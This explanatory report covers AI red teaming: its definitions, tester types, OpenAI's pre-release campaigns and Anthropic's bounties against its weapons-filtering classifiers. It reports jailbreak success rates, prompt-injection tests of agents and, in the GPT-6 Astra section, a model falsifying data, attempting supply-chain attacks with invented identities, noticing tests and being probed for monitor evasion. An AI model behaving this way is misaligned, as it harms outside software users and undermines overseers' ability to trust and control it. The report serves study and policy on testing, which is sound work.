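# Red teaming AI systems: who does it, who permits it, and how developers and courts judge it

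## What red teaming is and who does it

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find flaws in a system. With AI, it usually means trying to make a model or product do something its developer meant to prevent, such as giving dangerous advice or leaking private data. The testers record what happened and report it to someone who can fix the flaw. They may work for the developer, a government or a university, or independently. Who they work for matters because sending a prompt that one tester is paid to send can put another in breach of contract.

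An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes to get harmful output from a model. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving such output, such as a trained refusal, a text filter or account monitoring. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a series of them, that gets past a safeguard. The terms of use are the contract a user accepts, including the usage policies it incorporates.

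### From war games to chatbots

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The red team modeled Soviet behavior and the blue team represented the United States. The practice later spread to cybersecurity and business competition, where, as *Organization Matters* (2025) recounts, organizations use it to find vulnerabilities and challenge their own assumptions. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines the term broadly enough to include any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behavior, with or without a computer, provided that someone measures the results and uses them to improve a defense.

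Computer security uses a narrower definition that requires permission. The public glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, describes a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organization's defenses. Another entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, explains that in a full exercise a blue team defends against the attack over a significant period, in realistic operating conditions and under set rules. Under NIST's definition of a red team, a group that attacks a network without permission from whoever controls it does not qualify, however good its motives.

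*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) included an early proposal to bring red teaming to AI. It identified two suitable areas: the use of AI in cyber attack and defense, and adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs that cause models to make mistakes. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red teaming exercise, with backing from the White House and several technology companies.

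By 2023, Axios reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, the term had come to cover any AI program that lets users find out which prompts produce bad outputs. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that equating red teaming with typing prompts into a chatbot abandons part of what the term meant in cybersecurity and leaves out AI systems that are not language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also criticizes current efforts for focusing narrowly on technical flaws in the model and neglecting decades of security practice.

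The criticism is fair but incomplete. A real attacker targets the weakest part of a system, which may be a password or an employee. But anyone with an account can test a system by prompting it, which was not true of older forms of red teaming. That is why the testers include academics, reporters and opposing lawyers, and why permission to test is now debated.

### The official definitions

The best-known official definition comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. It added that dedicated teams most often do this work, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations, and risks from misuse.

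The argument about this wording is mostly over "often" and "most often". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the definition goes beyond security and does not strictly require an adversarial attack. The definition also lacks the word "authorized", so it can include a researcher who probes a chatbot without the developer's permission, whom the security definition of a red team excludes.

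President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but part of its definition is still in NIST's glossary. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* has the same wording as the first sentence of the order's definition, and takes it from a NIST publication on secure software development, SP 800-218A. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), instead defines the practice as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and places it within the wider field of software testing. Read literally, CISA's definition excludes a developer's own team, which most people in the industry would call a red team.

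There is no finished international standard for AI red teaming. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, registered a joint project on it in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its scope includes terminology, methods for planning and running a test, and procedures for reporting the findings. DIN, the German standards institute, still lists it as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

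The lack of an agreed definition of red teaming could cost a defendant money. Under a chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) that took effect on January 1, 2026, the state's attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a single violation that the offender cannot cure. But a court cannot hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The chapter defines neither term, so a Texas judge may one day have to decide whether a few hours of typing prompts qualifies.

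### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark gives every system the same questions or tasks and counts the successes. A pass means that the system reached a certain score on those items. The items stay the same whatever the system answers, whereas a red teamer tries something else after a refusal. *Reality Check* (2025) treats red teaming as a complement to such conventional evaluation and stresses that red teaming needs testers from varied backgrounds, since someone has to speak a language to notice that a model handles it badly.

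Penetration testing, the closest relative of red teaming, looks for a way through the security features of a particular computer system. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects several definitions, one of which mentions real attacks on real systems and data with the tools that actual attackers use. A NIST security control reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page describes the result as a degree of resistance within given constraints, such as time, resources and skills, so a pass has limits. Red teaming starts with who would attack and what they would want, and works out the vulnerabilities from there. In AI, it also covers failures that involve no break-in, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user.

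An audit compares a system, or the records and procedures of the organization behind it, with written requirements. A pass means the auditor found that the requirements were met at that time. Without attacking anything, an auditor can ask whether a company did any red teaming and what it did with the results.

A violation found in red teaming proves that a flaw exists, but a clean result shows only that the testers did not find one with the access and time they had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the methods empirically effective but warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, especially where several AI agents interact. It still sees a role for the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that companies tout new products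 as having gone through red teaming, which reassures the public and investors. A reader can conclude very little from that claim without knowing who tested the product, which version they tested and for how long.

### A worked example

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes that anyone planning a red-teaming exercise should first settle a few questions, including what is being tested, which threat the test models, what vulnerability it seeks and how to judge success. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website. It might decide to test the whole product, including the filters around the model. It might model the threat as an impatient customer with no technical skill, and look for breaches of the rule that the chatbot must never tell a customer to change the dose of a prescription medicine and must refer such questions to a pharmacist.

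A rule this specific is useful because two people reading the same transcript can agree on whether the chatbot changed a dose, even if they might disagree about whether it was "responsible". Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over abstract ethical principles, and that testers should model what real attackers might do.

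The tester begins with a direct question, and the chatbot refers her to the pharmacist. She then makes the request as part of an ordinary planning task, and the chatbot produces a plan that leaves out a prescribed tablet. That is a violation, and the prompt that produced it is a mild jailbreak. She records the date, the version of the chatbot, the whole conversation and the rule it broke. Then she runs 50 conversations of the same kind and finds violations in 6, so the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a violation, is 12 percent. The rate depends on how the pharmacy defines a violation. If it had counted only answers that name a new dose in milligrams, the rate for the same 50 conversations might have been zero.

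The developers add a safeguard, a second program that checks each draft answer for dosing instructions and, when it finds any, substitutes a referral to the pharmacist. The tester repeats the old conversations and tries new ones designed to get around the safeguard. She also asks about opening hours and refills, because a filter that blocks those questions would make the product much less useful.

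Even if 50 fresh attempts now produce no violation, the flaw may still be there. If the true violation rate were just under 6 percent, all 50 attempts would still come up clean about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a rate of that size with the usual 95 percent confidence. The result also applies only to attempts like the ones she made, so a different approach might still produce a violation.

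A customer at home could type the same words and get the same faulty plan, but she would have no authorization, and the terms of use might forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. She could also post the result online before the pharmacy knew about it.

### Who does the testing

The table sets out the usual arrangements. Individual contracts and programs differ, sometimes a good deal.

| Who tests | Who gives permission | What access they get | Who controls publication |
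|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | The developer, as their employer | The widest: often unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards switched off | The developer |
| Contracted firms and invited experts | The developer, by contract | Whatever the contract grants, often a model before its release | Usually the developer, through confidentiality terms |
| Government institutes | The developer, by agreement, or a law | Varies; can include unreleased models | The institute, within the limits of the agreement or law |
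| Paid outsiders | The developer, through published rules | The products that the rules list, sometimes a special test version | Often the developer, which can make payment depend on confidentiality |
| Academics | Often nobody; sometimes the developer, through an access program | Ordinary accounts, or models that anyone can download | The academics |
| Journalists | Usually nobody | Ordinary accounts | The news outlet |
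| Litigants | Usually nobody at first; a court can order access later | Ordinary accounts, then whatever the court orders | The parties, through their filings, and the court, which can seal them |

The people in the first two rows do much of their work before the public sees a model. OpenAI, for instance, invites outside experts to test models before release. Both groups also increasingly work with software. The best current practice combines automated and manual attacks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but *Organization Matters* finds that companies have not resolved how domain experts, automated tools, red teamers and users should work together.

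Government institutes test models and write guidance for others. An international network of AI safety institutes held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and Japan's institute released a red teaming guide in October 2024, according to a text from the British standards body BSI. In the European Union, the law now requires developers of the largest models to carry out adversarial testing.

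Paid outsiders mostly work through bug bounties, programs that pay for reports of flaws under published rules. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Microsoft paid 562 researchers over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 30, 2026, an average of about $7,900 per report. That total covers all of Microsoft's bounty programs, and AI flaws account for only some of it.

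Academics, journalists and litigants are in a weaker position because a developer that dislikes their work can close their accounts. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbor, a promise or law that would protect testers who follow stated conditions.

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) spans these categories. The company announced it on July 27, 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026), a post by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of its AI Red Team. Through the alliance, Microsoft makes unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some of these labs study how people can attack or abuse AI systems, others how AI can help defenders, and Microsoft says it does not want to steer their results toward its products. The alliance also includes a network of specialists who can join red teaming directly when a test needs knowledge of a particular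 language, region, technical field or type of attack. Microsoft says it set up the alliance because no single internal team has all the expertise the work now requires.

In the table's terms, the university labs are academics with a new source of money, and the specialists are closer to invited experts. The difference matters because a gift pays for research but does not in itself authorize anyone to attack a product, whether Microsoft's or another company's. Siva Kumar does not say what access either group will get or who decides what the specialists may publish. The labs have no required deliverables, which suggests that they decide for themselves what to publish.

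### Four questions for every case

Job titles do not settle whether a test is legitimate. A contractor can exceed her instructions, and a hobbyist can stay within the law. Four questions do more to separate the cases:

1. Did the developer permit the test?
2. Did the contract forbid it?
3. Did a law forbid it?
4. Was anyone outside the agreement affected?

The pharmacy's own tester has permission, breaks no terms or laws, and harms nobody. The customer at home has no permission and is probably breaking the website's terms. Whether she is also breaking the law depends on the country and on what she did, since breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime. She harms nobody else if the faulty plan stays on her screen.

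Permission from the developer does not settle the other questions. The pharmacy can waive its own terms of use, but it cannot waive a criminal statute or consent on behalf of strangers. If its tester persuaded the chatbot to send a real customer a message about the wrong dose, that customer would not have consented, even though the tester had the pharmacy's full permission.

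## How OpenAI uses invited experts to test a model before release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has invited outside experts to attack its most advanced models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The experts work under OpenAI's confidentiality terms.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs such a test, called a campaign. At each step, OpenAI makes choices that have drawbacks. It decides what it wants to know and whom to ask, picks a version of the model, prepares instructions and an interface, and turns the results into evaluations it can run again.

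### Choosing the questions and the testers

A campaign starts with threat modeling, or working out who might use the model to cause harm and how. OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the developers expect new abilities. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". In cybersecurity, for instance, staff might ask whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find and exploit a software flaw.

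A hypothesis makes findings easier to interpret, but staff can write one only for a danger they have already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues expect the outside experts to correct for this by narrowing or widening the areas during testing. The experts can do that only within their own fields, so the choice of testers limits what a campaign can find.

When testing GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Scientists tested the o1 models on biological experiment protocols and laboratory safety. The company also chooses testers who differ in language, location, age and education.

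Ahmad and colleagues note that intellectual property or legal constraints can make outside testing impractical, so some work stays in-house and outsiders may never see some sensitive parts of a system.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from "expert probing," in which invited specialists judge what a model can do. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tried biological scenarios of their own on a helpful-only model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. They then scored how much its answers would help a novice compared with an expert. The specialists had no safeguards to defeat, so their scores don't measure how hard it would be to get the same answers from the public product.

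### Choosing which version they see

The table summarizes what Ahmad and colleagues say about the main types of access. Safeguards can be part of the model itself, such as trained refusals, or part of the system around it, such as filters.

| Version | What testers can learn | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do early on, and how risky it is underneath | It says little about the safety of the product; it can be hard to use, may understate later abilities and may need separate engineering work |
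| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether refusals work, and what further training has added | It still does not match the safety of the product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether the filters and other outer layers work | It may lack the account monitoring and enforcement of the public version |
| After release | How the whole product holds up as users meet it | Users have had access too, so any harm may already have happened |

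Testing the earliest version best shows what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed. But a violation found in that version may be useless to the developers, because later training would have removed it anyway. A clean result can also mislead, because an early model may be unable to do a harmful task that the finished one can do. A developer needs at least two rounds of testing to learn both how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work.

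OpenAI ran several phases of expert testing for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. In August 2024 it published a system card, a public account of the model's tests. According to the system card, testers in the fourth phase spoke with the model in real time using the iPhone app's voice mode. This was close to ordinary use, though OpenAI reviewed and labeled the conversations with an internal tool.

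### Instructions, interfaces and records

OpenAI gives testers a description of the model, its known limits and existing safeguards, the areas that matter most, and a format for reporting. When it wants to discover new risks, it lets testers explore freely, which can reveal unexpected problems that are hard to count. When it wants to compare results, it specifies the areas, the threats and the form of the findings, which produces orderly data about problems already identified.

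The interface also influences the results. Testers can send large numbers of prompts automatically through an API, which lets other software connect to the model, but they need some technical skill and do not see what a customer sees. Testers using the consumer product see what customers see but work more slowly. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers side by side and ask set questions about each. These platforms make comparison easy and steer testers toward the set tasks.

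Testing gets harder when a model can act as well as talk. OpenAI observes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. A tester who studies an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, has to record what it did in other systems as well as what it said.

A tester's record typically contains the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons matter because two experts can rate the same answer differently, and OpenAI's staff cannot resolve the difference from the ratings alone. For example, a chemist may see little risk in instructions that alarm a lawyer.

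### Turning findings into repeatable tests

After a campaign, staff check each example against OpenAI's policies. Some examples clearly break a policy, but when no policy covers an example, the company has to write a new one or decide how it wants the model to behave. Testers and OpenAI can disagree about what is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues promise "careful consideration" of the results but describe no procedure for settling disputes.

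In the GPT-4o campaign, testers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. This could help fraudsters, and it was also a product fault because the assistant was supposed to use a preset voice. OpenAI built safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the output departs from that voice. Because the testers had varied accents, their recordings also helped OpenAI check whether the model performed and refused consistently for different speakers.

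For DALL-E 3, OpenAI turned a few human findings into a large automated test. In that system, a language model rewrites the user's request as a prompt for the image generator. Testers working with open-ended instructions found gaps involving misleading images, self-harm and sexually explicit content. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it enough to comply with policy before the generator made an image.

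Once built, a test like this takes little effort to run on every new version. But it covers only variations on its seeds, and when one model grades another, the grader's mistakes affect the score.

Some findings lead to new research instead of a safeguard. Testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI then studied whether one model could compress or encrypt a message that another could read.

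### The limits OpenAI acknowledges

Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming is not a panacea. Companies often change a product after the test, so earlier results may no longer hold. The work also takes more money and staff time than many smaller developers have.

Red teaming can hurt the people who do it, because they have to think like abusers and read what the model produces. The paper raises particular concern about testers from marginalized groups, who may be the targets of that material. It recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but does not report how many of OpenAI's testers have needed help.

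OpenAI restricts who sees records of little-known jailbreaks because people could use them as instructions for misuse. This is the best argument for secrecy, but it applies much more to the details of an attack than to the fact that one succeeded. Early access also creates a commercial problem because it gives testers with a research project or business on the side a head start over competitors.

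The paper also predicts that red teaming will get harder. As models improve at specialist subjects, fewer people can tell whether an answer about a laboratory method is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. As safeguards improve, each jailbreak takes longer to find. Automated attacks can take over some of the repetitive work and spare people some of the unpleasant reading, but experts are still needed to judge specialist answers.

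### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework, so the outside tests mattered more than usual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these:

| Tester | Subject | Access | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with its written reasoning visible for two | In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 |
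| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Attacks beyond the permitted scope, and how easily people can monitor the model | Astra with its raw reasoning, in simulated environments | Malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Biological abilities and safeguards | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, and two configurations with safeguards | With safeguards, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was meant to refuse |
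| Irregular, a security company | Hacking ability | Closed environments without public internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | A version with safeguards on | An estimated 8.5 percent chance that an attack works within 15 attempts, against 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol |
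| Four private red-teaming organizations, which OpenAI does not name | Jailbreaks | A test connection that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

OpenAI gave outside testers deep access in several cases, but only for a short time where it reports the duration. Apollo is the only tester in the table with a stated duration. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5, released in 2025, was more than two weeks and at most three. That figure is not strictly comparable with Apollo's, since other Astra testers may have had longer than Apollo.

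Apollo believes the low rates of misbehavior it found are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's real tendencies, given the brief testing window and signs that Astra was aware it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, this possibility appeared in Astra's reasoning in about half of the samples. Such awareness may make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

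AISI also ran out of time. It tested abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as solving hard problems without writing down any reasoning. It could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, so it made no claim about whether people can monitor Astra overall.

AISI's other test put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI modeled the test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects. Astra sometimes attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. In some runs it invented identities and first made honest contributions to win the developers' trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the behavior fell to 2 runs in 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but Astra often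 considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI is still studying how much this affected its behavior.

The clean result from the four private organizations may partly reflect how OpenAI counted jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behavior that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much of the model's ability remained, so an attack that worked but left the model confused might not have qualified. OpenAI reports that its own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its internal red team could read the model's reasoning and the confidential safeguard policies, while the outside testers could not. The two efforts may have differed in timing and in what they counted as success, but the contrast fits OpenAI's view that deeper access makes weaknesses easier to find.

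### What changed as a result

Earlier campaigns led to specific fixes. Testers of DALL-E 2, for example, found a class of prompts that got past its defenses against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before releasing the model.

For Astra, testing led to the clearest change in "dots", the always-on agents built on the model that OpenAI announced on September 29, 2026. Internal and external testers posed as colleagues, shops and other software agents and tried to extract data or hijack the agent. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when the agent asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation rules and reports that this fixed the problems in the selected scenarios it retested, even when the user had told the agent never to ask permission. Some weaknesses remained, but OpenAI launched dots because it judged that the attacks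 needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

The effect of the other tests is harder to trace. OpenAI says it tracked what the four private organizations reported, had a process for rapid repairs, and fixed the jailbreaks from its own searches. It does not name any change to Astra that followed from Apollo's or AISI's work. Those results may have affected the decision to release, but a reader of the system card cannot tell how.

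### Who controls the verdict

The developer picks the testers, usually pays them, sets the terms of access and decides whether to release the model, so critics reasonably doubt that such a test is independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Their views carry some weight because they know the arrangement first-hand. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors include staff of Apollo and METR, which have both tested OpenAI's models.

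OpenAI has published parts of its contracts for pre-release testing, and they support much of this complaint. Outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements that cover their own results and even the terms of the contract. They may publish research for noncommercial purposes only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing. One excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and also exempts noncommercial research on publicly available versions. Helpful-only models are never released to the public, so this exemption doesn't cover them, and the findings that require the deepest access are also the hardest to publish.

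OpenAI defends its confidentiality terms by saying that it could not share unreleased models without them. It says that it reviews publications to protect secrets and correct factual errors, and that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. METR, Apollo and Irregular have published their own reports on OpenAI models after review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders can help confirm whether a developer's internal tests measure the right things.

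Outsiders have also changed OpenAI's methods in some cases. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI estimated the worst a malicious user could do by retraining it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods instead, over several weeks. It then listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, which it did not do in the Astra card.

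Invited testers do report bad results, and OpenAI has published some of them. Its system card includes Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders and Apollo's warning about its test. But nobody outside can check what else the testers found. A company's right to approve a report can also affect what it says even if the company never uses that right, because a tester who hopes for another contract may soften a sentence in advance. No public evidence shows that this happened here, and the secrecy would make it difficult to detect.

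The objection is correct about control over the release decision, which is separate from control over the wording. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient. None of the outside testers had a vote. Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company, and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

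Brundage and colleagues propose rules for that purpose. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would choose their own criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. These proposals concern whole organizations, including their security and internal decisions, so they go well beyond red teaming a single model.

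Little of this is in force. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require audits from January 1, 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Since developers commission the audits, they will presumably still choose and pay the auditors.

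On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, ANI reported that month. Both promises are voluntary. The word "embedded" suggests that evaluators would stay inside the company and see more than a visitor can in three days, which would address the shortage of time that Apollo and AISI described.

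Embedded evaluators' independence depends on who selects and pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can delay a release. A promise to embed them does not settle these questions. Their freedom to publish may matter most. Under the contract terms OpenAI disclosed in 2025, an embedded evaluator who found a serious flaw in an unreleased model would still need the company's written approval to tell the public.

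## Anthropic's paid attempts to break a safety filter, and what such results show

OpenAI picks its outside testers one by one. A bug bounty can reach many more people, and its published rules give participants permission to attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several bounties on Constitutional Classifiers, a filter built to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has published how many people took part, how long they worked and what they earned, so outsiders can examine what the results show.

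A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. In the early 2025 version, one classifier checked what the user typed, and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it and could cut the answer off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the work, gives the example of recipes for mustard, which the list allows, and for mustard gas, which it forbids.

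### The bounty round

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, describes the first round. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, hosted it for about two months. About 800 people applied, and a Claude model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

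Participants received ten questions about weapons and a description of how the filter worked. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic focuses on these because an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as the answers of a helpful-only model. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. For most of the round, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

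Participants sent in 113 reports, and 85 remained after Anthropic removed duplicates and inapplicable reports. None answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000 hours" of work for this round. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated it from usage logs and calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. At the central estimate, active participants worked about 26 hours each on average, and Anthropic's $95,000 in payouts came to about $20 an hour. A well-funded group that wanted a weapon could spend far more,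 and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a mistake in Anthropic's setup of the test system. The mistake let Claude write up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed.

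Willison (2025), a software developer, objected on his blog to making a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on the harm. If a project takes dozens of difficult steps, an attack that fails on half of them may not be much use, but a partial jailbreak is enough for a harm that needs only one good answer.

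### The public challenge

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a demo online and invited anyone to attack it. Two days later, the company began offering prizes of $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak.

| | Bounty round | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339, open to anyone |
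| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on all four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Version tested | A prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic | A demo for which Anthropic gives no refusal rate |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak and three other passes |

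Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid all four.

The two results are compatible because people were attacking different systems. The prototype in the bounty round refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to deploy it. By the time the paper came out, the company had built improved classifiers against chemical weapons. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, 4.4 percent succeeded with these classifiers, compared with 86 percent without them. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak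 Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the host describes the target of the challenge as a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the demo also dealt with chemical weapons, it probably used something close to the improved classifiers, but Anthropic does not say so explicitly in its post.

The public may have succeeded because the demo was more permissive, because more people tried, or because the test conditions favored attackers. An automated grader told participants right away whether an answer had enough detail, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In its ordinary service, it could watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter and fix weaknesses it found.

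### The classifiers of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems that Anthropic tested through later bounties, with top payments between $25,000 and $35,000. The newer systems judge an answer together with the question that led to it. In the latest one, a check that uses very little compute reads the Claude model's internal activity and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier.

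Because the bounties differed in size, Cunningham and colleagues compare the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions and each of those answers is, by the grader's score, at least half as detailed as that of a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak in the table is an attack that got answers this detailed to all eight questions.

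| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

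The last generation combined two classifiers in the same way as the system of early 2025, and more testing revealed four universal jailbreaks in it. The testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one.

The two-stage system is the most instructive of the four because the bounty result alone would have given readers too much confidence in the filter. Participants sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

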